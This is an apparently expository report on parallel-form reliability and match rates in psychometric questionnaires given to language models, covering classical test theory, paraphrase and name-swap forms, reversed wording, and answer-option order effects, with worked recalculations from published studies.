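# Parallel-form reliability and the match rate in questionnaires given to language models

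## Parallel forms, and why they are used on language models

Parallel-form reliability is the degree to which two versions of a test, written to measure the same thing equally well, give the same results. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea for tests given to people. Researchers now apply it to large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive) because they give these models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, including personality inventories, surveys of moral values, and short stories that test reasoning about other minds. A model will nearly always return an answer, but that answer may depend on the exact wording of the question. Comparing two versions is one way to check whether it does.

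*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models a six-item questionnaire about queries that are hard or impossible for models, such as requests for live data, and a second version that reversed the logic of the statements. The models rated each statement from 0 to 100 according to their confidence. To use an invented example, one version might include "I can look up today's share prices" and the other "I cannot look up today's share prices". A model that gives 100 to one statement should give 0 to its reversal. For several of the models, including ChatGPT and Mistral-7b, agreement between the two versions was near 0 on weighted kappa, a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated answers would produce.

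The low agreement has three possible explanations. The model may have had no stable estimate of its own abilities, so that each rating depended on the wording of the statement. It may have had an estimate, but the word "cannot" distorted its answers. Or it may give high ratings regardless of the statement. Li and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and write of limits in "cognitive flexibility or contextual understanding". Low agreement can't show which explanation is right, but it is reason enough not to quote the first set of ratings as the model's view of itself.

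Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined published conclusions about how far models and people agree on moral questions. They found that biases in the presentation of the answer options had confounded the results.

### Items, constructs and forms

An *item* is one question or statement in a questionnaire. A *construct* is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion. The Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, has 44 items for five constructs. "Has an assertive personality" is one of the items for extraversion. The respondent rates each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the tester averages the ratings for each construct.

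*Reliability* is how far a test gives the same result when conditions that should not matter change. *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. A test must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable without being valid, as one result from Li and colleagues illustrates. ChatGPT scored exactly 3.00 on extraversion, with a standard deviation of zero across the items, so it must have scored at the midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree", on every item. These scores could not be more consistent, but a model would also produce them if its training had taught it to avoid describing itself, and in that case the 3.00 has nothing to do with extraversion.

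Testers distinguish several kinds of reliability by what they vary. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methodological framework for psychological research with language models, restates the usual kinds for models. Test–retest reliability is consistency across separate occasions with the same instrument, internal consistency is consistency across several items on one construct, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across equivalent wordings or formats.

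How much two forms may differ is partly a matter of convention. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 05* (2026), a reference chapter on theories of reliability, defines a test form as a specified set of measurement conditions and alternate forms as different sets of similar conditions. These conditions include the tasks, the mode of administration and the scoring, so alternate forms can differ in more than the wording of questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* also takes a broad view, including changes to option labels and response formats as well as wording. Other researchers use a narrower definition.

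### The classical model

The theory behind parallel forms goes back to Charles Spearman, who worked out in 1904 how measurement error weakens a correlation. Classical test theory, which later psychometricians built on that work, treats each observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. "True score" has a technical meaning: it is the average that a respondent would reach over infinitely many independent sittings of the same test. The name carries no promise that the test measures the right thing. The error averages out to zero and has no correlation with the true score. Across a group of respondents, the variance of the observed scores therefore splits into two parts:

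var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores X that comes from true scores T, var(T) / var(X). A value of 1 means that all the differences between respondents' observed scores are differences in T, and a value of 0 means that they are all noise.

Nobody can observe T, so nobody can compute this ratio directly. Parallel forms get round the difficulty. Two forms are parallel when every respondent has the same true score on both and the error variance is equal on both. Write the two observed scores as X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, and assume, as the theory does, that the errors on one form have no connection with the errors on the other. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ then reduces to var(T), because every term that contains an error vanishes. The two standard deviations are equal, so their product is var(X). Dividing the covariance by that product gives the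 correlation:

corr(X₁, X₂) = var(T) / var(X)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores rather than error. It can't be estimated from a single column of scores, so the tester gives both forms to a few hundred people and correlates the two columns. With a true-score variance of 16 and an error variance of 4 (invented figures), the correlation would be 16/20, or 0.80.

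The assumptions can fail in ways that the correlation does not always reveal. If the error variances differ, the correlation is the geometric mean of the two forms' reliabilities, not the reliability of either one. If the second form is harder by the same amount for everybody, the correlation does not change, and only a comparison of the average scores shows the shift. Shared error is worse, because it is included in T. For example, a respondent who tends to pick the first option will do so on both forms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a teaching chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, gives the example of a model that judges the output of others and favours a particular position. Reliability analysis does not detect that systematic bias.

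Developers of tests for people can check whether two forms meet the conditions by comparing their means and variances in a large sample. When the tests are given to language models, the argument that the forms are equivalent usually relies on what the items mean. Li and colleagues, for instance, describe making parallel forms by paraphrasing items or changing the objects in them. A careful paraphrase is a good reason to expect equal true scores but doesn't guarantee them, so when a model's answers differ between forms, one possible explanation is that the forms are not equivalent.

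### With one respondent there is nothing to correlate

Reliability in the classical sense depends on both the test and the population taking it. If the error variance in the example stays at 4 but the same test is given to a more uniform group, with a true-score variance of 1, the reliability drops from 0.80 to 1/5, or 0.20. The test is as precise as before, but the respondents are harder to tell apart because their true scores are closer together.

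A single language model yields one total score on each form, so the scatter plot has only one point. With no variance between respondents, the formula for the correlation divides zero by zero, and the result is undefined. Stanford AIMS Lab defines reliability as the share of variance due to the "person", which in an AI evaluation is the model, and that variance cannot be estimated from one model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review of the field, notes that reliability in human testing usually concerns consistency across a population of distinct individuals, whereas work on language models often treats the model as a single entity.

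Running the forms more times on the same model does not make the correlation useful. If a tester runs each form a hundred times in fresh conversations and pairs the scores, all hundred pairs share one true score. The scores then vary only because of error, and since the errors are independent, the expected correlation is zero. A model whose scores hardly vary from run to run would do no better on this statistic than one that answers at random.

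A correlation computed item by item, across the 44 items of a personality inventory, reflects variation among the items rather than among respondents. Llama3-70b, another of the models that Li and colleagues tested, averaged 4.89 on agreeableness and 1.50 on neuroticism. Any respondent that rates flattering statements high and unflattering ones low will show a similar profile on both forms, and so will have a high correlation between them, whether or not it differs from other respondents.

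Fresh runs can also be used to check directly whether two forms meet the condition of equal true scores for one model. A true score is defined by infinitely many independent sittings, which are only a thought experiment for people because they remember the questions. A model in a new conversation normally has no access to the previous one, so a tester can average many runs of each form and compare the two averages. This comparison measures differences within a single respondent rather than a correlation.

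### Making a population out of models or personas

A tester can get around this problem by supplying the missing population. They can give both forms to many models and correlate the scores across the models. Or they can give both forms to one model under many persona prompts, which are short character descriptions placed before the questionnaire, and count each persona as a respondent.

Samples of language models tend to be small. Li and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to nine models from five developers, while the human averages they list for comparison come from 3,387,303 people. On extraversion, seven of the nine models scored between 3.00 and 3.50. The other two, Mixtral-8\*7b at 2.14 and Mixtral-8\*22b at 4.25, account for about 90% of the squared deviations from the mean (calculated here from the published scores, not reported in the paper). A correlation between these scores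 and scores from a second form would therefore depend mostly on whether those two models, both from the same developer, kept their positions relative to the others.

A study can test many models without treating them as a population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), an evaluation of tests on sexism, racism and morality, reports that Coda-Forno and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to 12 models in 2023, using alternate forms and random permutations of the answer options. They assessed each model separately and found acceptable reliability for six of the 12. A correlation across the 12 models would have given one figure for the questionnaire and none for any particular model.

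A tester can write as many personas as the budget allows, but also decides how much they differ. Under prompts that described it as an extravert, Mixtral-8\*7b's extraversion score rose from 2.14 to the maximum of 5. Suppose half the personas in a hypothetical population have a true score of 5 and half have a true score of 1, with an error variance of 0.25. The true-score variance is 4, so the reliability is 4/4.25, or about 0.94. In a second hypothetical population, of bland personas with a true-score variance of 0.1 and the same error variance, the reliability is only about 0.29. Neither figure describes the model as people normally use it.

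A high coefficient from personas is still evidence that the model can carry an assigned character from one form to the other, which a social scientist needs in order to simulate survey respondents. It is nearly irrelevant to whether the model has a trait of its own. Li and colleagues found that detailed personality prompts made the scores within a trait more uniform for almost all models, so some of the consistency measured in a persona study may come from the prompt.

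### Comparing one model with itself, item by item

The other approach is to drop the correlation, take one model, pair each item on the first form with its counterpart on the second, and count how often the results agree. Li and colleagues took this approach, and they call the share of paired items with the same result the *match rate*.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*, as the 2024 paper was titled when it was revised in October 2025, presents a benchmark of thirteen datasets on personality, values, emotion, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend) and motivation. The nine models in the 2024 text include GPT-4, ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama3, all long since superseded, so the paper's reliability checks remain more useful than its scores. Psychometrics assumes that people have psychological attributes, but evidence that language models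 have them is lacking, a problem that most earlier questionnaire studies had passed over. The paper therefore adds five kinds of reliability check to the tests.

| Check | What varies | Where they applied it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | The item, within one construct | Personality inventories, cultural orientation survey | Standard deviation of item scores |
| Parallel forms | Question type, objects, characters or logic of the items | Moral dilemmas, false-belief stories, imposing-memory stories, self-efficacy ratings | Side-by-side results for the dilemmas, match rate for both sets of stories, weighted kappa for the ratings |
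| Inter-rater reliability | The model that grades open-ended answers | Personality vignettes, strange stories | Weighted kappa, agreement rate |
| Option position robustness | The order of the answer options | Emotion tests, false-belief stories | Standard deviation of accuracy, match rate |
| Adversarial attack robustness | Persuasive text in favour of the less ethical choice | Survey of human-centred values | Change in accuracy |

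The list omits test–retest reliability, although the paper names it among the traditional kinds. The omission matters because the models ran at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word, and at 0.5 a model can answer the same form differently on two occasions. This randomness alone may account for some of the disagreement between two forms.

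The paper also gives two purposes for the parallel-forms check. In the main text, the check is meant to gauge the stability of psychological attributes, but in the appendix it is meant to examine "prompt sensitivity". A low match rate could come from either prompt sensitivity, which is a fault in the procedure that a better questionnaire might reduce, or an unstable attribute, which is a fact about the model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes the same difficulty as a dual challenge, because the instrument may be badly designed and the subject's responses shift with context.

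The match rate and the correlation between scores can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Suppose ten models take an 18-item test, the length of the imposing-memory task, and all of them get every item right on both forms. Each model has a match rate of 1, but the correlation across the ten is undefined because the scores don't vary. Now suppose the ten models differ in ability and each scores exactly four points lower on the second form. The correlation is 1, but no model can have a match rate above 14/18, about 0.78, because at least four of its items must have changed from right to wrong. The match rate reflects any change within a model, but not whether the test can tell models apart. This makes it a sensible measure of whether one model's answers are stable. However, a match rate of 0.80 is not equivalent to a reliability coefficient of 0.80, so the customary thresholds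 for the coefficient (around 0.8 for personality research, 0.9 or more for high-stakes testing) don't apply to the match rate.

Li and colleagues list parallel forms and option position as separate checks, and they regard the option-position check as specific to language models. Under the broad definition in *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 05*, however, a questionnaire with its options reordered could count as another alternate form. The two checks also share a measure, since Li and colleagues used the match rate for both on the false-belief stories. In these stories a character holds a mistaken belief, for example about what a mislabelled container holds. Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b were the models with low match rates when the options were reordered. When the container's label and contents were swapped, Li and colleagues singled out Mixtral-8\*7b for its low match rate.

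## Forms that differ in wording or content

A tester who writes a second form has to decide how much of the first to keep. The change can be as small as replacing a colon with a question mark, which keeps every word, or as large as writing new extraversion items, which keeps only the construct. The table below lists the usual changes from smallest to largest. A *keyed answer* is the answer scored as correct or as showing the attribute. The last column gives the explanation of the original answers that becomes less likely if the two forms agree.

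| Change | What stays the same | What agreement counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Every word of the item | Dependence on the exact characters |
| Paraphrase | Meaning, answer scale, keyed answer | Recall of an item memorised word for word |
| Names and genders | Plot, question, keyed answer | A link between a name or gender and an answer |
| Exchanged objects | Structure of the story (the keyed answer changes) | A preference for one word, or an association between words |
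| Question type | The scenario | Dependence on one way of asking |
| Reversed wording | Topic and answer scale (the keyed answer flips) | A habit of agreeing |
| New items | The construct | Dependence on any particular item |

### Punctuation and paraphrase

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared a form whose prompts ended with "Your answer:" to one whose prompts ended with "Your answer?". Most of the 17 models kept at least 75% of their answers on average. A change in punctuation would rarely alter a person's opinion about sexism, so the changed answers could reflect the models' sensitivity to punctuation. They could also reflect random sampling, because the models ran at their default temperatures, at which a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

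*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and includes three items that appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the 139 cases where a model gave a valid answer both times. This rate comes from too few items to be used as a correction for other studies. Still, a tester who sees 75% agreement after changing the punctuation can't assume that the change affected the answers.

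Average answers were much more stable than individual ones. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale, and the models' average answers to them correlated at 0.915 between the two. A match rate compares individual answers, so it is lowered by changes that largely cancel out in an average over 35 items.

A paraphrase changes an item's wording but is meant to keep its meaning. "Has an assertive personality" might become "Speaks up firmly" (an invented example). Researchers paraphrase mainly because a model may have memorised the original items. Published questionnaires circulate online, so the training data may include them, perhaps along with typical answers. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers not to reuse published items word for word. According to Lin, systematic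 differences in performance between forms that differ only in wording suggest that the model is retrieving training data. Agreement between forms is weaker evidence that it is not, because a model might recognise a reworded item and repeat the answer it learned for the original.

### Paraphrase and question order in PERSIST

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested rewording on a much larger scale. They used their framework, PERSIST, to collect more than 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models took the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. A Qwen3 model wrote 100 rewordings of every item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. In a separate condition,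 the researchers kept the original wording and shuffled the order of the questions 250 times.

Tosato and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for these tests to keep random variation low. They asked the questions one at a time within a single conversation, so the model could see the earlier questions and answers each time it responded. They point out that shuffling the questions introduces variability only when the model can see them, so question order affects the answers through context.

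PERSIST measures consistency by the standard deviation of a model's ratings of the same item across runs, not by a match rate. Under reordering alone, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. As a hypothetical example, an item would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if the model rated it 4 in 90% of runs and 3 in the rest. Two runs picked at random would then agree on the item 82% of the time (calculated for this report). An average of 0.3 across a questionnaire could also come from many items whose ratings never change and a few whose ratings change a great deal.

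Ratings varied less in larger models. Tosato and colleagues warn that this may partly be a ceiling effect, because the larger models gave more extreme ratings, and ratings near the end of the scale have less room to vary.

They then compared variability under paraphrase with variability under reordering. For the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, they found no significant difference (p = 0.244). For the four larger models, paraphrase increased variability (p < 0.01). One possible reason is that question order already changes small models' answers so much that new wording adds little variability.

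The result for the larger models comes from only four models. The study uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for similar paired comparisons, and with four pairs that test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.125 (calculated here), so the reported figure presumably comes from treating individual items as observations. If so, the result is good evidence about these four models but much weaker evidence about large models in general. Across all the models, the correlation between size and the effect of paraphrase was 0.39, with a p-value of 0.067, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

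The models may have been unstable because the items made no sense for them. To test this, Tosato and colleagues rewrote items about human experience as statements about a language model's behaviour. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the adapted questionnaires varied about as much as answers to the originals (p = 0.286). The rewriting goes well beyond paraphrase, since a gloomy style of answering is different from depression, so the two questionnaires shouldn't be treated as parallel forms. But the comparison doesn't require parallel forms, because it measures how much the answers to each questionnaire vary, not whether the two sets of answers agree.

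The study includes two more recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in a test of reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers reordered the questions and compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Across the pooled Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, answers varied more with reasoning on. The researchers ran this test at temperature 0.6, so some of the variation came from random sampling. The paraphrase results apply to open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which newer releases have since outperformed.

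### The same item inside different prompts

A tester can also leave the item alone and reword the instruction around it. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, a paper on measuring social bias in language technology, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) make the case for counting the results as parallel forms. Their examples include CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentence pairs. One pair describes a discovery as unexpected from a female astrophysicist in the first sentence and from a male one in the second. Testers originally compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences. When they ask the model in words instead, they have to choose an instruction, such as "Which of the provided options is more realistic?" or "Which sentence better reflects reality?"

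The argument is that the instruction is only there to make the model answer the item, so the model should give the same answer under two instructions that mean the same. Using the benchmark with each instruction then gives two versions of one test, and the agreement between them is parallel-form reliability. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of language models varies significantly between prompts, and some evidence that bias scores do too. They conclude that researchers should measure this agreement and improve it.

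Earlier researchers changed the word lists behind some bias measures, for example by using plurals or capital letters, or reworded sentence templates without changing their meaning. Van der Wal and colleagues call these checks only "something akin to" parallel-form reliability, because nobody had designed the altered versions as parallel forms.

In classical test theory, whether two forms are parallel doesn't depend on what their author intended. But intention does affect what a failure means. If a developer offers two forms as interchangeable, disagreement between them counts against that claim. If a critic changes a word list and the score changes, the developer can reply that the new list measures something else.

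The argument is weakest in requiring that the instructions mean the same thing. A model could reasonably judge the remark about the female astrophysicist "more realistic", as something that people say, and still deny that it reflects reality. Its two answers would differ because the questions differ. Van der Wal and colleagues also give contamination, the presence of test items in training data, as a reason to create second versions of a benchmark. New instructions don't address contamination because they leave the text of the items unchanged.

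### Names, genders and objects

Li and colleagues changed the names and genders of the characters in the Imposing Memory task, a test of reasoning about what people think other people think. In one of its two stories, Sam needs stamps, and his classmate Helen directs him to a shop that has moved. Sam asks his friend Pete whether she misled him on purpose. The model answers Yes or No to statements about the story, such as that Helen thought Sam did not believe she knew where the shop was. Changing the names leaves the plot and the correct answers the same, but a model's answers should change if they depend on an association between a name and a state of mind.

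They hardly changed at all. The counts in this table come from the published percentages and match rates (calculated here).

| Model | Correct answers out of 18 | Match rate | Items whose result changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 11 | 0.94 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 1.00 | 0 |
| GLM4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Llama3-8b | 13 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Llama3-70b | 16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mistral-7b | 10 | 0.94 | 1 |
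| Mixtral-8\*7b | 15 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Mixtral-8\*22b | 12 | 1.00 | 0 |

The paper's main text gives every match rate as above 0.9, but the lowest is 0.89. The overview of datasets lists 18 items, whereas the appendix describes two stories with nine questions in total. The correct count is 18, because a match rate of 0.94 is 17/18 and no number of matches out of nine rounds to it.

Only four of the 162 pairs of results differ, even though the models ran at a temperature of 0.5. This is good evidence that the names had little influence on the answers, but much weaker evidence that the models were following the characters' thoughts. Mistral-7b had a match rate of 0.94 despite getting only 10 of 18 items right. Qwen-Turbo and Mixtral-8\*22b each missed six items and then missed the same six under the new names.

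Changing the names also wouldn't reveal a habit of agreeing. Since the keyed answers are the same on both forms, a model that said Yes to everything would have a match rate of 1.00. The change doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model trained on the story could probably recognise it with new names. Li and colleagues conclude that their results for the task are reliable, but the check supports this only for the choice of names.

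Exchanging objects is a stricter test because the correct answer changes too. In one false-belief story, a bottle labelled "wine" contains beer, and in the parallel version, a bottle labelled "beer" contains wine. A model that simply prefers the word "wine" can't be right about the character's belief in both versions.

A small change in content can produce a different question. Lin cites a result by Shapira and colleagues on a false-belief story, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Lin takes the drop as a sign that the model relied on superficial cues, which may well be right. But an object on top of a box is usually in plain view, so a character who walks in may know something that the character in the original story does not. The two stories are therefore not parallel forms, although they differ by only one word, and a paraphrase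 that replaces every word can be closer to the original in content.

### Question types, reversed statements and new items

Two forms can describe the same scenario but ask different types of question about it, as Li and colleagues did with their moral dilemmas. Lin describes a case in which Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on faux pas, remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know a relevant fact. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker knew the fact, but succeeded when asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. Lin attributes the failure to an unwillingness to commit without high certainty. If so, the direct question measured caution as well as social reasoning, while the likelihood question measured mostly social reasoning. A low match rate between the two would then reflect a real difference between the questions and wouldn't show that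 the model's social reasoning was unstable.

Reversed wording is the most direct test for a habit of agreeing. Lin reports a finding by Sühr and colleagues that models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A tester who had used only the second statement would have recorded an extrovert. The "can" and "cannot" versions of the self-efficacy questionnaire also reversed the wording. However, a negative statement can be harder to process than a positive one, and rejecting both statements in a pair may not be a contradiction, since someone can be neither very outgoing nor very reserved.

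Two forms can also have entirely different items and share only the construct they measure. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, gave models thirteen published questionnaires, two of which measure extraversion. The extraversion score is the average of eight ratings on the Big Five Inventory and the sum of 23 two-option answers on the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. Huang and colleagues note that such overlaps allow cross-validation. If a model scored as strongly extraverted on both, the result would be unlikely to depend on the wording of one item.

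But no item on one questionnaire has a counterpart on the other, so there is no match rate to compute. The scores are also on different scales, and the tester can't tell whether an average of 3.5 agrees with a sum of 14 without comparing each with the scores of a reference group. If the two did conflict, the questionnaires might be based on different ideas of extraversion. With forms this different, reliability is hard to separate from validity. Van der Wal and colleagues class comparisons between separately designed measures as evidence of convergent validity, the part of construct validity concerned with whether different measures of the same attribute agree.

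### Telling an unstable model from unequal forms

Suppose a model gives 4 to "Has an assertive personality" and 2 to "Takes charge of other people". It may have no stable tendency to describe itself as assertive, or it may have answered two different questions consistently, since a person can be assertive without wanting to direct anyone. The match rate counts a disagreement in either case. The two answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the tester needs separate evidence that the forms are equivalent.

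Expert review is the check that takes the least work. According to Lin, reviewers should check that the new wording preserves the meaning, the tone and the content relevant to the construct. A careful reviewer would probably reject "Takes charge of other people" on those grounds. In PERSIST, two of the study's own researchers did the review. This is common and better than no review, but people who have edited a paraphrase are not its most critical readers. Review also can't establish how respondents will react to an item. Lin therefore recommends that when a language model has written the second form, researchers also give both forms to the intended respondents and show that the measurements are equivalent.

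*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is a study of how conversations with language models affect people's values. In a pre-study, 100 people answered all 57 items of a values questionnaire, and the researchers treated three blocks of the items as parallel forms. They computed an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one form gives higher scores than another. For a single block, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across four broad value dimensions. The researchers also ran 24 equivalence tests on the average scores, some between pairs of blocks and some between a block and the full questionnaire. Such a test requires showing that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin, which is more demanding than failing to find a significant difference, since that failure may only mean that the sample was small.

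All 24 tests passed with a margin of 0.5 scale points. The largest gap between two blocks was 0.37 points, which occurred on two of the four dimensions. Those two dimensions would have failed with a margin of 0.3 (this report's inference from the published gaps). Researchers can therefore use the blocks to detect a one-point shift in someone's values, but to detect a 0.2-point shift they would also need to vary which block comes first.

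*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* also compared models with 150 people in the United States, who took the original questionnaires and reworded versions that GPT-5 had drafted and two researchers had adjusted. Most models met the standard set by these people's consistency, but the standard was lenient, because a model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among people. The participants also took both versions in one session and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have remembered their earlier answers. Repeating the original version in a further sitting would show how much of the inconsistency came from the rewording and how much would have occurred without it.

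For items with a right answer, the tester can compare difficulty, meaning the share of respondents who answer correctly. If 90% of people get an item right on one form and 60% get its counterpart right on the other, the second item is harder and some disagreement on that pair is unavoidable. The sample has to include respondents of different abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of asking schoolchildren to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1). These questions distinguish among the strongest pupils, but all the others probably score zero. In a class of weaker pupils, two forms made of such questions would look equally hard even if one was much harder.

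Evidence from people establishes that two forms mean the same to competent readers, but not that a particular model has the same true score on both. If a model has memorised the original items, the forms are unequal for that model even when people agree that they mean the same. The tester who paraphrased the items was looking for this inequality. If the human evidence is good, the tester can fairly attribute a consistent difference between the model's scores on the two forms to how the model handles the text.

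Results from several models can help show whether mismatched answers come from the items or from a particular model. If most models change their answers on the same few items, the two versions of those items probably differ in meaning or difficulty. If one model changes its answers on items that the others answer consistently, the cause is more likely that model. This comparison requires results for each item, not just one match rate per model.

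## Forms that differ in the order of the answer options

A tester can also make a second form by changing only the order of the answer options. If the first form offers "(A) Postpone the plan" and "(B) Proceed with the plan", the second offers "(A) Proceed with the plan" and "(B) Postpone the plan". The wording stays the same, so nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. If the model's answer changes, the likely causes are random sampling and *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or its label.

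### How order can decide an answer

A model may favour an answer option because of its position in the list. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that human survey respondents may also favour the first options (primacy) or the last ones (recency), depending on the task. The favoured position also varies in models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, cites a survey-based study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which models clearly favoured the last option, whatever it meant. Other researchers have found a preference for the first option.

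A model may also favour a label. Testers often ask for a single letter, and the model gives each letter a probability. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "A", for example, might appear more often in English than "D", which could raise its probability whichever option it labels. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that this preference for particular labels was the main cause of order effects. Preferences for a position in the list were less regular and depended on the model and the task.

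Or the model may fail at symbol binding, the term researchers use for connecting an option's label with its content. To choose postponement on the second form above, the model has to output "B", the letter now beside that option. A model could favour postponement on both forms and still output the wrong letter on one.

Swapping the contents under fixed labels can't separate a preference for first place from a preference for "A", because the first option is "A" on both forms. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* ran into this problem. Its researchers moved the correct answer through places A to D and found that some models avoided D, but they couldn't tell whether the letter or the last place was responsible. A third form that moves the labels and leaves the contents where they were would separate the two:

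| Options as the model reads them | Always picks first place | Always picks "A" | Always picks postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Postpone, (B) Proceed | Postpone | Postpone | Postpone |
| (A) Proceed, (B) Postpone | Proceed | Proceed | Postpone |
| (B) Postpone, (A) Proceed | Postpone | Proceed | Postpone |

*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) exchanged the option labels in a Myers-Briggs personality test for eleven models and measured agreement with kappa. With letters as labels, kappa was 0.01 for Llama-2 and 0.09 for Llama-3, so their answers before and after the exchange were almost unrelated. Letters still gave a higher kappa than numbers for four of the eleven models, including Yi (0.67 with letters, 0.01 with numbers), so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that numbers consistently work better. Researchers apparently have to find the better label format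 separately for each model.

### Swapping two options

The clearest way to see position bias is to compare the options the model chose on each form. The *choice-level match rate* is the share of items on which it chose the same content. With two options, a model that consistently prefers the same content has a match rate of 1, and one that flips a fair coin has an expected match rate of 0.5. A model that always chooses the first option has a match rate of 0, because the first option is different on each form. The tester has to compare content rather than letters, because a program that compares letters will report perfect agreement for a model that always answers "A".

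Real models probably mix these behaviours. Suppose a model follows the content on a share *s* of the items, picks at random on a share *r*, and picks the first option on the rest. The expected match rate is then *s* + *r*/2. A match rate of 0.80 could come from a model that follows the content on 80% of items and picks the first option on the other 20%, or from one that follows the content on 60% and picks at random on 40%. A rate well below 0.5 is strong evidence of position bias, but a rate above 0.5 doesn't rule it out.

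Li and colleagues swapped the two options in their Human-Centered Values survey. Each of its 57 scenarios sets a human interest, such as privacy or a reliable electricity supply, against something like a company's profit, and the model chooses between an approved action and a disapproved one. Because there are only two options, an answer changes between right and wrong exactly when the chosen action changes, so the published match rates are also choice-level match rates. The last two columns below are calculated here from the published accuracies and match rates, assuming that each accuracy comes from one of the two orders compared.

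| Model | Accuracy in one order | Match rate | Results changed | Possible accuracy in the other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94.74% | 0.82 | 10 | 77–88% |
| GPT-4 | 94.74% | 1.00 | 0 | 95% |
| GLM4 | 96.49% | 0.95 | 3 | 91–98% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 84.21% | 0.86 | 8 | 70–98% |
| Llama3-8b | 100.00% | 0.70 | 17 | 70% |
| Llama3-70b | 94.74% | 0.95 | 3 | 89–100% |
| Mistral-7b | 85.96% | 0.93 | 4 | 79–93% |
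| Mixtral-8\*7b | 100.00% | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Mixtral-8\*22b | 98.25% | 0.98 | 1 | 96–100% |

ChatGPT's results show how the ranges are calculated. It got 54 of 57 items right in the reported order, and 10 results changed in the other order. At best, all 3 wrong answers became right and 7 right answers became wrong, which leaves 50 right, or 88%. At worst, all 10 changes were from right to wrong, which leaves 44 right, or 77%. In either case, accuracy in the other order was lower than the reported 94.74%.

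Llama3-8b had a perfect score in the reported order, so every change had to be from right to wrong. In the other order it got 40 items (70%) right. It ranks joint first of the nine models on the reported accuracies, but in the other order it would be last or joint last. The swap lowered its accuracy by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 25 for Li and colleagues' most effective persuasive text, an appeal to logic in favour of the disapproved action.

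The way the survey was written probably helped Llama3-8b get its perfect score. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write scenarios from a prompt that put the approved action under "Option A" and the disapproved one under "Option B", and their published examples use the same order. If the whole survey does, a model that always chose the first option would score 100% in the original order and 0% after the swap. In that case, Llama3-8b would have chosen the first option in both orders on 17 items and the approved action in both orders on the other 40. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is a poor explanation because it would be as likely to produce gains as losses. Sampling could account for some of ChatGPT's 10 changes.

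Six of the nine models had match rates above 0.9, and Li and colleagues describe the consistency of most models as satisfactory, which seems fair for those six. But this survey is an easy test for several of them, and swapping the order of the options is more informative on questions where the answer is less obvious from the content.

### More than two options

A list of *k* options has *k*! possible orders: 2 for two options, 24 for four, 120 for five and 5,040 for seven. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, describes running every permutation as impractical and uses random shuffles and a reversed order instead. Testers can choose from several designs that use fewer orders than the full set.

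| Design | Orders for five options | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | The middle option keeps its place |
| Rotation (the first option repeatedly moves to the end) | 5 | Most options keep the same neighbours |
| Moving the keyed answer through every place | 5 | Works only for items with a keyed answer |
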